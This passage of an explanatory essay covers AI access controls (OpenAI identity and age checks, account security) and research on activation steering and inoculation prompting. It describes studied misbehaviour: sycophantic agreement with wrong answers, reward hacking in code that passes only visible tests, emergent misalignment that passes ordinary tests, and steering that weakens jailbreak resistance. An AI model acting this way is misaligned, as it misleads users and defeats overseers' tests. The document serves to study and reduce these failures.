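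A failed identity check can be harder to overturn. In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user reported losing Daybreak Blue after more than a month because of a fault that OpenAI had confirmed. OpenAI asked the user to verify again, and the system judged them ineligible. According to the user, support staff said they could neither restore the earlier result nor change the new one. Another user wrote that the same thing had happened to them in August.

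In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a third person reported failing re-verification after letting a paid plan lapse, although OpenAI had approved the same identity before. These reports come from the users themselves, who may not have known the reasons for the refusals, and they don't show how common the problem is. But if support staff cannot change a wrong result, the user has no effective appeal, even if such mistakes are rare.

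### Predicting who is under 18

ChatGPT's age prediction starts from the opposite default. OpenAI began introducing it in January 2026 to identify accounts that probably belong to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model bases its prediction on how long the account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user discusses.

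When the system predicts that a user is under 18, ChatGPT reduces graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, depictions of self-harm, and content that encourages dangerous challenges or unhealthy dieting. The user can still study, write and ask questions. OpenAI also uses this teen experience when it has too little information or is unsure of someone's age. In these cases, as in verification, the safeguards apply until the user shows that they are unnecessary.

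An adult can be placed in the teen experience even after giving an adult date of birth at sign-up. A prediction can also change later, so this may happen after months without restrictions. OpenAI then emails the user and prompts them to verify their age. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT removes the restrictions and OpenAI stops predicting that user's age, so the mistake should not recur.

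In January, OpenAI promised that users wrongly placed in the teen experience would always have a quick way to correct the error. Its help page now says that age verification is not available to every account. Adults who were moved out of the adult version by an updated prediction can verify at any time, but others have to check whether their account offers the option. An adult placed in the teen experience from the start may therefore find it harder to leave.

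Adults soon complained, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some paying subscribers had been put in the teen version. Several objected less to the restrictions than to the age check needed to lift them, and one said they would cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. OpenAI replied that it never sees the images and that Persona deletes them, within seven days according to the help page. TechRadar wrote that OpenAI receives only a yes or no from Persona, but the help page says it receives a date of birth or an age prediction.

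OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction is "not perfect", but neither its announcement nor its help page gives an error rate. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the complaints come from a few adults or a large share of them. If, hypothetically, 1 million of 10 million accounts belonged to minors and the system identified 90% of those minors, it would miss 100,000.

| Share of adults wrongly identified as minors | Minors in the teen experience | Adults in the teen experience | Share who are adults |
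|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900,000 | 90,000 | 9% |
| 5% | 900,000 | 450,000 | 33% |
| 15% | 900,000 | 1,350,000 | 60% |

Minors are a much larger share of users than weapon makers are, so even a mediocre predictor could select a group made up mostly of minors. In all three rows, some adults would be angry, but their complaints wouldn't show how many minors the system misses. A teenager whom ChatGPT treats as an adult has little reason to report it. Outsiders also can't tell whether the errors fall more often on particular groups, such as adults who work at night or teach teenagers.

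OpenAI could estimate both false positives and misses from data it probably has. The number of adults who verify their age after being wrongly classified as minors gives a minimum for false positives, since some others will accept the restrictions or leave. To estimate misses, OpenAI could run the predictor on accounts whose owners have said they are under 18, without giving it their stated age. Teenagers who lie about their age may behave differently from those who don't, so this test would probably undercount misses.

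Age is only a signal of risk, even if it is predicted perfectly. OpenAI bases the restrictions on research into how teenagers perceive risk and control impulses. That research gives reason to expect more harm among teenagers on average, but it doesn't show how much each teenager benefits from the restrictions. A 17-year-old researching a war may gain little from a filter on graphic violence, while a 25-year-old in distress might gain more from limits on self-harm content than many teenagers would.

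### Identity checks and people without institutions

Verification makes users resolve the developer's uncertainty about them. Honest users have to hand over documents, and some will accept a worse model instead. In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a user objected to providing government ID and a selfie video on top of paying $2,400 a year. Losing anonymity may matter more than the money to a researcher who works anonymously because their findings embarrass powerful organisations. OpenAI defends the programme by saying that safeguards applied without any knowledge of the user have long hindered legitimate security work, and that it wants very few people to need the programme.

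People without an employer to vouch for them are at a further disadvantage, particularly in biology. Anthropic's life-sciences programme is for organisations, and OpenAI considers biological researchers only if they work at approved organisations. An independent biologist may be as careful as one at a university and still have no way to apply. In cybersecurity, individuals can apply to OpenAI on their own, but a company's access is limited to approved internal users, so a security firm can't share its access with small clients that would struggle to qualify themselves.

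OpenAI says in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that defenders should have broad access, but that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". It has also committed $10 million in credits to defensive work and invited applications from teams with a record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Nonprofits, volunteers who maintain open-source software and operators of critical infrastructure can seek subsidised access through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, although applying doesn't guarantee eligibility. Subsidies help organisations that can't afford the models, but not people who fail the identity check. A newcomer may also need access to build the record that OpenAI looks for in grant applicants.

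Denying some applicants access may be justified if the possible harm is large enough. Under the threshold rule, a developer with no evidence about an applicant should treat them like any other member of the public. But institutional affiliation is only a rough guide to risk. Requiring it excludes careful independent researchers while admitting any careless or malicious employee of an approved organisation.

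### Stolen and misused accounts

Lifting safeguards for some accounts also gives thieves a reason to steal them. In the example above, 1 exploit request in 50,000 from verified professionals was harmful. If thieves took over 1 verified account in 400, and each stolen account sent as many exploit requests as an honest one, about 1 request in 400 would be harmful. That exceeds the professionals' higher cut-off of 1 in 500, so the exemption would no longer be worthwhile.

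OpenAI has responded by making the accounts harder to steal. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys* (2026) reports that, from 1 June, individual members using the most capable and permissive cyber models had to turn on stronger account security. This replaces passwords with physical security keys or passkeys (cryptographic login credentials). It also shortens login sessions and removes account recovery by email or text message, which thieves often use. From 1 September, the passkey had to be stored on a physical device, and members who didn't comply returned to standard access. When OpenAI announced the June rule, it said organisations could instead confirm that their own login system resists phishing.

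The added security means that an honest user who loses every key and backup can't recover the account through OpenAI's support staff. This risk seems reasonable for a tool that can find unknown weaknesses in widely used software, provided that users understand it before they enrol.

A security key can't stop the rightful owner from misusing the account. An ID check shows who someone is but not what they intend, though people may be less willing to commit a crime under their own name. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that OpenAI also plans stronger barriers to keep unauthorised people from joining. These barriers would help against impostors, but not against members who pass the check honestly and later commit crimes.

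For them, OpenAI relies on its usage policies, the safeguards that remain in place and its customers' own controls. It advises companies whose AI agents can take sensitive actions to compare each action with the work they have authorised, keep records, and block actions when nobody can review them. Before using GPT-6 Cyber, a more capable model that OpenAI treats as Critical, customers must also list the internet addresses they will send requests from. This makes stolen credentials less useful elsewhere, but an employee working from an approved address can still misuse the model, so much of the protection depends on the employer's monitoring.

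## Predicting what steering will change

Classifiers and account checks target particular requests or users, whereas steering mainly targets behaviours. For example, a developer may want a model to flatter users less without becoming less polite or less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The developer would benefit from knowing beforehand whether steering will reduce flattery and what else it will change.

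Researchers have tested signals for both on open-weight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. These are small by current standards, so the results may not hold for the leading developers' models.

### Computing a direction from contrasting examples

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, shows how to compute a steering direction from a data set on short-sighted choices. One question offers $10 now or $100 after a week. The researcher attaches the short-sighted answer to the question, runs the model and records its activations at one layer, then does the same with the patient answer and subtracts the second list of numbers from the first. The average of these differences over many questions is the steering direction:

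s = (1/n) × Σ(aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Here n is the number of questions, and aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the activations for question i with the short-sighted and the patient answer. Adding a multiple of s at that layer should make the model more short-sighted, and subtracting it should make the model less so.

Because s is an average, it can fit some questions badly. Each list has 4,096 numbers in Llama 2 7B Chat, the Meta model that Braun used, but lists of two are enough to show the problem:

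| Question | Difference between the two answers | Cosine similarity with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 1) | 0.96 |
| 2 | (4, 0) | 0.89 |
| 3 | (−3, 2) | −0.50 |
| Average | (2, 1) | – |

Cosine similarity measures how far two lists point the same way, whatever their size. To calculate it for lists a and b, multiply the matching numbers, add up the products and divide by the lengths of both lists:

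cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For the first two questions, the average points roughly the same way as the question's own difference. For the third, it points more against that difference than with it. If the third difference reflects how the model represents the choice in that question, adding the average, (2, 1), will make the short-sighted answer less likely there and more likely in the other two.

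The format of the answers can also make steering's effects inconsistent. Braun describes earlier work in which some of the inconsistency came from models preferring particular answers, such as "A" over "B" or "Yes" over "No", even though the training examples were balanced.

### Will the target behaviour change?

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how often steering pushes individual cases the wrong way. They used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each set covering one behaviour or attitude. For each set, they computed a direction from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. They measured how much steering changed the logit difference, which is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next word.

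Steering moved the model towards the intended answer on average, but away from it on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across data sets. At 50%, the developer's guess about which way steering will move the model on a given question is no better than chance, although the average shift can still be positive if the shifts towards the intended answer are larger.

A shift in the wrong direction changes which answer is more likely only if it takes the logit difference below zero. Counting just the two answers, a fall from 3 to 2.5 lowers the probability of the intended answer from 95% to 92%, while a fall from 0.2 to −0.3 lowers it from 55% to 43%, making the other answer more likely. The one-third figure therefore overstates how often steering changes an answer for the worse.

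Two properties of the training examples predicted where steering would work. One was directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each question's difference and the steering direction, which is 0.45 in the toy example. Braun and colleagues found high agreement in the six data sets where steering worked best. In the six where it worked worst, the differences were scattered, and some were at right angles to the steering direction.

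The other property was how little the two groups of activations overlap. The researchers projected every activation onto the line through the two group averages, so that each became a single number, and calculated the discriminability index:

d′ = (difference of means) / (pooled standard deviation)

The pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two groups' variances. A large d′ means the groups are far apart relative to the spread within each. Data sets with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer questions that steering moved the wrong way. Data sets with higher directional agreement showed the same pattern, and the two measures were correlated.

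Both are benefit signals, and they take little compute because the developer only runs the model twice on each of a few hundred questions, without steering it. The developer should preferably calculate them on questions it did not use to compute the direction. Each activation contains thousands of numbers, so a small sample will separate to some extent by chance. They are not risk signals, because a model may have a very clear internal direction for a behaviour it almost never shows.

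If a model represents a behaviour badly, the developer can't easily make steering work by rewriting the training examples. Braun and colleagues tried seven formats, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and attached answers. The resulting directions for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07, which is almost unrelated, to 0.86. Yet the directions worked about equally well on average, and all tended to succeed or fail on the same data sets.

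Braun's master's thesis, which appeared online in 2026, extends the analysis and reaches the same conclusions. It uses the same model and the same 36 data sets, so it isn't an independent confirmation. Braun attributes the failures to the simplicity of the method, which adds one fixed direction even though the model may represent the behaviour in a more complicated way.

Some evidence suggests that the pattern extends beyond one model. In the earlier work that Braun describes, the behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama 2 also tended to be easy to steer in a Qwen model with twice as many parameters. Steering also had less effect in that work when researchers added prompt instructions encouraging or discouraging the behaviour. A developer with many system prompts should therefore not assume that a direction effective with one will work with all.

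### A study that found no such signal

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, seem to contradict this. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles, deception and imitations of public figures. They then compared the separation between each behaviour's positive and negative examples with how strongly the steered model showed that behaviour, and found a correlation of −0.045. With 50 behaviours, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.32 and 0.24, so the study rules out a strong positive relationship but not a weak one.

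However, Bas and Novak did not divide the separation by the spread within each group. The effect of leaving this out can be large:

| | Behaviour A | Behaviour B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the means | 8 | 4 |
| Standard deviation in each group | 8 | 1 |
| d′ | 1 | 4 |
| Examples on the wrong side of the midpoint | 31% | 2% |

The last row assumes both groups follow a bell curve. Behaviour A has twice the gap of B, but A's groups overlap heavily, while B's barely overlap. A developer would choose A if ranking by gap, but B if ranking by d′. If d′ is the better guide, the raw gap could easily fail to predict anything.

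The raw gap also shrank as Bas and Novak added examples, while steering improved. The gap would shrink in this way if chance differences inflate it in small samples. It is also unclear what the gap measures, because the paper describes it in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between the examples' trait scores. If it is a difference between trait scores, the result is not evidence about the geometry that Braun and colleagues studied.

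The two studies also measured different outcomes. Braun and colleagues measured how far steering changed the model's preference between two fixed answers. Bas and Novak had GPT-4.1 score how strongly free-text answers showed the trait, from 0 to 100. They used the score of the steered answers and did not subtract the score of the unsteered ones. Suppose steering raises a model's score for agreeableness from 85 to 90 and its score for resembling a pirate from 5 to 60. Agreeableness has the higher final score, but the pirate score rises eleven times as much. A signal that perfectly predicts the change could therefore still predict the final score poorly.

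Either difference could explain the disagreement, and the published results don't show how much each contributes. A researcher could find out by calculating d′ and directional agreement for the 50 behaviours and comparing them with the change from the unsteered score. So far, d′ has support only for multiple-choice questions on Llama 2. A low value is a good reason to consider another measure before putting work into steering, while a high value justifies only a trial on free text.

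Bas and Novak do offer a cruder signal, the type of behaviour. They compared steering with simply telling the model to adopt the trait.

| Type of behaviour | Trait score with steering | Trait score with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

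Steering worked as well as an instruction for general dispositions, but much worse where the model needed specific knowledge, such as facts about Marie Curie. This is mildly encouraging for safety, because developers mostly want to steer dispositions. But the experiments strengthened the misaligned behaviours, whereas developers want to weaken them, and subtracting a direction may work less well than adding it.

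Steering also made the answers worse. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with about 80 with an instruction, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. Both scores fell steadily as the researchers steered more strongly, while the trait became stronger at first and then weaker. A well-chosen steering strength would avoid some of this damage, so a developer should compare strengths before rejecting a direction.

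### What else will change?

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, looked for side effects more systematically. They listed 67 behaviours, from asking clarifying questions to detecting harmful intent, and measured how steering each one affected the others in three open-weight models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B).

For each direction, a model answered 96 prompts, including coding problems, complaints from upset customers and borderline-harmful requests. The researchers steered at five strengths and collected four answers to each prompt at each strength, for a total of 1,920 answers per direction and about 128,000 per model. A separate model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers then fitted a straight line to show how each score changed with steering strength, and kept only the effects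 that were unlikely to be due to chance.

Between 47 and 52 of the 67 directions reliably changed their target behaviour, depending on the model. These directions also changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours on average. On Gemma-3-4B, steering "initiative", the tendency to offer unrequested suggestions, affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected 9. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the side effects.

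Many of the effects are small, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points between the strongest steering against the behaviour and the strongest steering towards it. A developer who steers in only one direction from the normal setting can expect about half that. Some of the largest effects were on Gemma-3-4B, where steering the model to give clear explanations of its policies raised initiative by 1.09 points over the full range, and steering it to add security protections to code raised initiative by 0.92.

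One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. Directions that made answers more elaborate tended to add examples, explanations and suggestions together, and directions that made answers terser removed all three. A developer can therefore predict many of the side effects by checking whether steering makes answers longer and fuller. However, nearly half of the significant effects came mostly from other patterns, including most of the effects on safety behaviours in the two Gemma models.

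The scores are open to question because they matched a human's ratings less closely than they matched a second model's. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 on the answers both scored. One of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the model's scores, and the two rankings matched well enough to meet the team's own standard for only four behaviours, including harmful-intent detection and empathy. For most of the others, the measured side effects are changes in the scores one model gives another's answers, and users might not notice the same changes.

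### Why similarity between directions is a poor guide

Ong and colleagues tested whether the similarity between steering directions predicts side effects. For example, if the direction for concise answers has a high cosine similarity with the direction for rudeness, making the model concise might also make it rude. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in effects on behaviours they had held back for testing. The best of several refined versions of this measure explained 23%, and which version was best depended on the model.

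The effect of one behaviour on another often differs from the reverse effect. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. When the researchers split the prompts into random halves, both effects kept their signs in both halves for at least 95% of these pairs.

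No symmetric score can predict such a pair. Let f(A, B) be any measure of similarity between the directions for A and B. Similarity does not depend on order, so

f(A, B) = f(B, A)

Any fixed rule that turns this score into a forecast predicts the same effect for A on B as for B on A. If the first effect is positive and the second negative, one of the two forecasts will be wrong, however the researcher defines similarity.

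Asymmetry explains only part of cosine similarity's errors. If 26% of the mutually linked pairs have opposite signs, a symmetric score must get one of the two effects wrong in each of those pairs, but it could still get every other effect right. Its accuracy across all mutually linked pairs could then reach 87%, or 91% if the share is 18%, and cosine similarity does much worse than that.

To protect safety, developers sometimes compare a new steering direction with the one for refusing requests, and treat low similarity as a sign that steering will leave refusals alone. Ong and colleagues tested whether this similarity correlates with the measured effect on refusals. In all three models, the estimated correlation was slightly negative, and the uncertainty ranges allowed at most a weak positive correlation. Low similarity is therefore weak evidence that steering will leave refusals unchanged.

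### Forecasting side effects from ordinary text

Ong and colleagues' alternative uses only answers from the unsteered model, between 1,288 and 2,039 of them per model. It has three steps:

1. Train a probe for each behaviour. The probe reads the activations at a layer after the one the developer will steer, and estimates how strongly the answer shows the behaviour.
2. Fit a linear map, a table of numbers that predicts the activations at the later layer from those at the steered layer.
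3. Pass the steering direction through the map, and compare the result with each probe.

If v is the direction for behaviour A, W the map and r the probe for behaviour B, the forecast effect of A on B is

(Wv) · r

Suppose v is (1, 0) and the map turns it into (0.5, −0.8) at the later layer. If the probe for conciseness is (0.2, 1.0), the forecast is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 1.0 = −0.7, so steering should make the model less concise. Comparing v directly with the probe would give +0.2 and the opposite forecast.

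The method represents the steered behaviour with a direction and the possible side effect with a probe, so its forecast for behaviour A's effect on behaviour B can differ from its forecast for B's effect on A. It can also forecast side effects on behaviours that nobody can steer reliably, since the probe only has to detect them.

To test the forecast, the researchers left out each behaviour's measured results in turn and predicted its effects without them. They limited the main test to the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could recognise well. The rank correlation between forecast and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, where 1 is a perfect ranking. This means the forecast put two behaviours in the right order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With all 67 behaviours included, the correlation fell to between 0.16 and 0.30.

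The forecast was better at telling whether a behaviour would rise or fall. For the tenth of effects it ranked as largest, it was right in 68% to 78% of cases. Always guessing the more common sign was right in 50% to 58%. That is a low bar, however, and plain cosine similarity did almost as well as the forecast on the same test:

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise or fall correct, forecast | 68% | 78% | 71% |
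| Rise or fall correct, cosine similarity | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Large effects among the top five, forecast | 25% | 34% | 26% |
| Large effects among the top five, average sensitivity | 54% | 44% | 42% |

In a direct comparison, Ong and colleagues found that the forecast had a small advantage over cosine similarity, but they could not distinguish it from zero on any model. The forecast has two clearer advantages. It ranked all the side effects significantly better than plain cosine similarity in five of six tests, and it covers behaviours that have no reliable steering direction of their own.

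The last two rows show how many of each method's five highest-ranked behaviours had effects in the largest tenth. A simple average did much better than the forecast. Some behaviours, such as initiative, respond to almost any steering, so a developer can do well by listing the behaviours that changed most when it steered other behaviours. The affected behaviour explained 34% to 49% of the variation in effect size, compared with only 5% to 15% for the steered behaviour.

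Most of the forecast's error seems to come from the probes rather than the map. When the researchers steered the model and gave the probes the real change in activations, the rank correlation was only 0.27 to 0.45. Probes trained on ordinary text may be inaccurate on the unusual activations that steering produces. Better probes could therefore improve the forecasts considerably, but a more accurate map probably wouldn't.

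### Using the forecast to plan an audit

These results are good enough to help a developer choose what to check first. If it can examine only a few behaviours before using a new steering direction, it should start with those that are sensitive to steering in general, and use the forecast to predict whether each will rise or fall. When the forecast identifies a large effect, it is right about the rise or fall at least 90% of the time, so many of its mistakes concern effects too small to matter.

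The forecast can't show that steering is safe, because a developer who checked only the behaviours it flagged would miss many large side effects. Flagging the top tenth of predicted effects caught only 18% to 23% of the large effects. Flagging half caught 62% to 69%, when a random half would have caught 50%. The forecast also doesn't give sizes in points, which the developer would need in order to include side effects in the cost c of the decision rule.

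Forecasting also saves little work when a developer has only one direction in mind. Measuring one direction in full takes 1,920 answers, about as many as the researchers needed to train the probes and the map. Based on their computing times, that measurement takes roughly three hours on a single graphics processor, so the developer should measure the side effects directly. With 50 candidates, full measurement would take 96,000 answers, while the forecast would still need about 2,000, so forecasting is more useful for narrowing the list.

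Directions that are longer after passing through the map tend to change the model more overall. The rank correlation between this length and the measured total change was 0.51 to 0.79. Part of this reflects how strongly the researchers could steer each behaviour before the text broke down. After they adjusted for strength, the correlation was about 0.6 on two of the models, but on Gemma-3-4B it was 0.27 and could have been due to chance. A developer could use this length to discard the directions likely to be most disruptive, then test the rest.

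### Weaker resistance to adversarial prompts

An audit can still miss a side effect if it uses the wrong prompts. Ong and colleagues included borderline-harmful requests, but they didn't test jailbreaks. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) found that a model can keep refusing ordinary harmful requests after steering and still become much easier to jailbreak.

They steered four models with up to 8 billion parameters to reduce over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They used five steering methods and tried to protect genuine refusals, in most methods by adding harmful requests with proper refusals to the examples of good behaviour. They then tested the models on harmful requests, both alone and with 25 known jailbreak texts placed in front.

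The table gives results for the simplest method, the difference between averages described earlier. The safety scores run from 0 to 1 and come from a model trained to detect harmful content.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84% → 92% | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen 7B | 84% → 94% | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
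| Llama 3B | 68% → 100% | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2B | 63% → 81% | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

The score on jailbreaks fell for all four models, and by half on Llama 8B. It fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 0.05 to 0.30. The methods that most reduced over-refusal generally also lowered this score the most. On three of the four models, a developer who tested only plain requests would see more helpful answers and almost no loss of safety.

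One of the five methods removes the part of the steering direction that overlaps with the direction for genuine refusals. The result would pass the similarity check, and plain refusals held up well. But safety on jailbreaks still fell by 0.09 to 0.25, which supports Ong and colleagues' conclusion that low similarity to the refusal direction is weak evidence of safety.

Goyal and Daumé suggest an explanation based on the Qwen model's activations. Putting a jailbreak text in front of harmful requests moved their activations much closer to those of harmless requests. A steering direction that makes the model more willing to answer harmless-looking requests would then also make it answer harmful requests disguised this way. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot of one layer, so the explanation is plausible but not established. If it is right, limiting steering to requests that trigger a detector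 would help only if the detector could recognise the disguised ones.

Whether the damage outweighs the gain depends on how common jailbreaks are. Suppose the safety score is the share of safe answers, and an answered jailbreak does 10,000 times as much harm as a wrongly refused harmless request. On Llama 8B, steering makes the model answer 8 more of every 100 harmless requests that look dangerous, but also 28 more of every 100 jailbreak attempts. Steering is then worthwhile only if the model receives more than 35,000 such harmless requests for every jailbreak attempt. A company's internal assistant might meet that condition, but a public chatbot probably wouldn't.

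Goyal and Daumé found the same problem outside refusals when they steered models to rely on a document in the prompt if it contradicted what they had learned in training. The models followed relevant documents more faithfully and could still answer from memory when they had no document, but they became more likely to be misled by irrelevant documents. In both cases, steering left a related ability intact under normal conditions but weakened it under difficult ones, so an audit needs difficult versions of its prompts as well as ordinary ones.

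Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, try to prevent such side effects instead of predicting them. They replace one component of the model at the steered layer and train the replacement with steering applied. The training rewards the intended change in behaviour and penalises any change in how the model answers harmful requests. A developer can then compute a steering direction for the altered model in the usual way.

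The researchers used this to steer models towards accepting correction from humans. They tested 1,073 harmful requests from three data sets they had not used in training. With one steering method, the attack success rate was 42% on the original Gemma-3-4B and 14% on the altered version, and steering worked about as well on both. On Gemma-3-12B, the rate fell from 35% to 13%. The main tests used harmful requests without added jailbreak texts, so they don't show whether the replacement would prevent the weakness that Goyal and Daumé found.

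Training a replacement also makes steering less simple, and the developer has to list the behaviours it wants to protect before training begins. A forecast like Ong and colleagues' could suggest behaviours to include. Resistance to jailbreaks should be on the list whatever the forecast, because probes trained on ordinary answers may fail to predict that it will fall.

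## Testing before a change in training

A developer can switch steering off if it has unwanted effects. A training change is harder to reverse, because it alters the model's weights and the developer has to pay for another training run to try something else. Comparing 20 versions of a training prompt, with five runs each to average out chance, would take 100 runs. If a test beforehand narrowed the 20 versions to three, the comparison would take only 15.

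Further training may not repair the damage either. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to write insecure code. This causes emergent misalignment, in which malicious behaviour spreads to unrelated subjects. They then trained the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Even after 10,000 examples, models could pass the usual tests and still give malicious answers when a prompt asked for the reply as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure-code training.

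Mixing harmless data in from the start also hid the misalignment. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary test questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for code formatting. A developer who tested the model only with ordinary questions would probably release it.

### Inoculating against sycophancy

Suppose a developer wants to teach a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In every available training example, the user proposes a correct answer, and the model praises the user before working through the steps. For example, one user asks whether the answer for 192 and 160 is 32, and the model replies that the reasoning is impeccable. Because the users in these examples are always right, the model may learn to be sycophantic and agree with users instead of checking their work, which does harm when a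 user is wrong.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Gemma 2B Instruct on data of this kind. They added an instruction such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to every training prompt, left the answers unchanged, and removed the instruction for testing. Most instructions that told the model to treat the user as correct made it less likely to confirm wrong answers, on this task and others. Most also slightly reduced its accuracy on the trained task.

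Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that this works because the instruction already makes the model tend to agree, so the training answers are less surprising and training changes the weights less. Anthropic has used the method in its production training. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, cite a reported reduction of 75% to 90% in the emergent misalignment that comes from reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

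### Choosing the prompt before training

Wichers and colleagues propose a test that needs no training run:

1. Write several candidate instructions that ask for the unwanted behaviour.
2. Give each one to the model as it is before training, and measure how often the behaviour appears.
3. Train with the instruction that draws out the most.

In the sycophancy example, the developer would show the model users' wrong solutions and count how often it calls them correct under each candidate instruction. The researchers checked the test by training with each candidate and correlating how strongly it had elicited the behaviour before training with how well it inoculated the model. The square of that correlation is the share of the variation in inoculation success that the test accounts for.

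| Unwanted behaviour | Model | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher scores for restaurant reviews that mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 | 81% |
| Toxic replies to Reddit posts | Qwen 2 7B base | 0.69 | 48% |
| Sycophancy in maths | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 | 32% |
| Code that passes only the visible test | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 | 32% |
| Code that passes only the visible test | Qwen 2 7B base | None, as no prompt elicited it | – |

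These correlations probably overstate how well the test ranks serious candidate prompts. The researchers included neutral and unrelated instructions, such as "Answer in English", which would neither elicit the behaviour nor inoculate against it. Including them raises the correlation even if the test does not separate good inoculation prompts from mediocre ones.

The sycophancy results show this weakness. The test correctly rejected the worst candidates, because every instruction that elicited no more sycophancy than usual also failed to inoculate. But three instructions that elicited a lot of sycophancy also inoculated poorly. Small changes in wording mattered too, and replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in the instruction above made it much less effective. Training with instructions to praise the user reduced the model's praise afterwards, but most of these instructions did not reduce its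 agreement with wrong answers.

The test can also rule out instructions that would have worked. None of the prompts made the Qwen 2 base model write code that passed only the visible test, probably because nobody had trained it to follow instructions. Yet after training with two of the four inoculation prompts, it wrote better code than before, even though every training example contained the bad behaviour. On Mixtral, a worked example of such code did not elicit the behaviour when used as a prompt, but it inoculated well. The Qwen model did respond to prompts asking for toxic replies, so a developer has to check that the test works for each behaviour as well as each model.

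Tan and colleagues provide better evidence that the content of the prompt matters. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with four different prompts. A prompt calling the model a malicious, evil assistant reduced emergent misalignment, as did one saying that its code often contained subtle errors. A third prompt, worded much like the second but which did not mention errors, had no such effect, and neither did a meaningless string. Using one prompt in training and another in testing therefore does not explain the benefit by itself.

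They also changed what a prompt elicits without changing its words. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write in Spanish whenever the prompt said "You are Bob". After this training, "You are Bob" inoculated the model against learning Spanish from new data, which the prompt had not done before. This is closer to showing cause and effect than a correlation across prompts, although similar training that linked "Alice" to capital letters had a weaker effect.

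On this evidence, the elicitation test is good enough to shortlist prompts. A developer should still train small pilot models with several of the strongest prompts, plus a differently worded one in case the test underrated it.

### Choosing which examples to inoculate

If every training example carries the instruction, none shows the wanted behaviour without it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested a more selective approach on six data sets. Most examples in these sets showed a wanted and an unwanted behaviour together. In one set, the model introduced itself, as intended, but was also sycophantic.

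Only 5% of the examples were clean, meaning free of the unwanted behaviour. The researchers paired these with varied ordinary prompts, repeated them until they made up 25% of the training, and inoculated the rest. In all six cases, this selective method led to less of the unwanted behaviour under prompts that did not ask for it than inoculating every example did. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted behaviour. Repeating the clean examples explains only part of the improvement, because the selective method still did better when the researchers repeated the same examples in both methods.

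The unwanted behaviour increased substantially when the researchers put sycophantic or otherwise bad answers among the supposedly clean ones, but inoculating clean answers by mistake made little difference to it. Wichers and colleagues likewise found no significant loss of performance when they inoculated entirely clean data, although instruction-following fell in the Reddit setting. A developer should therefore inoculate any example it is unsure about, because inoculating a clean example by mistake does very little harm, unlike a classifier's false positive.

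### Traits that no prompt elicits

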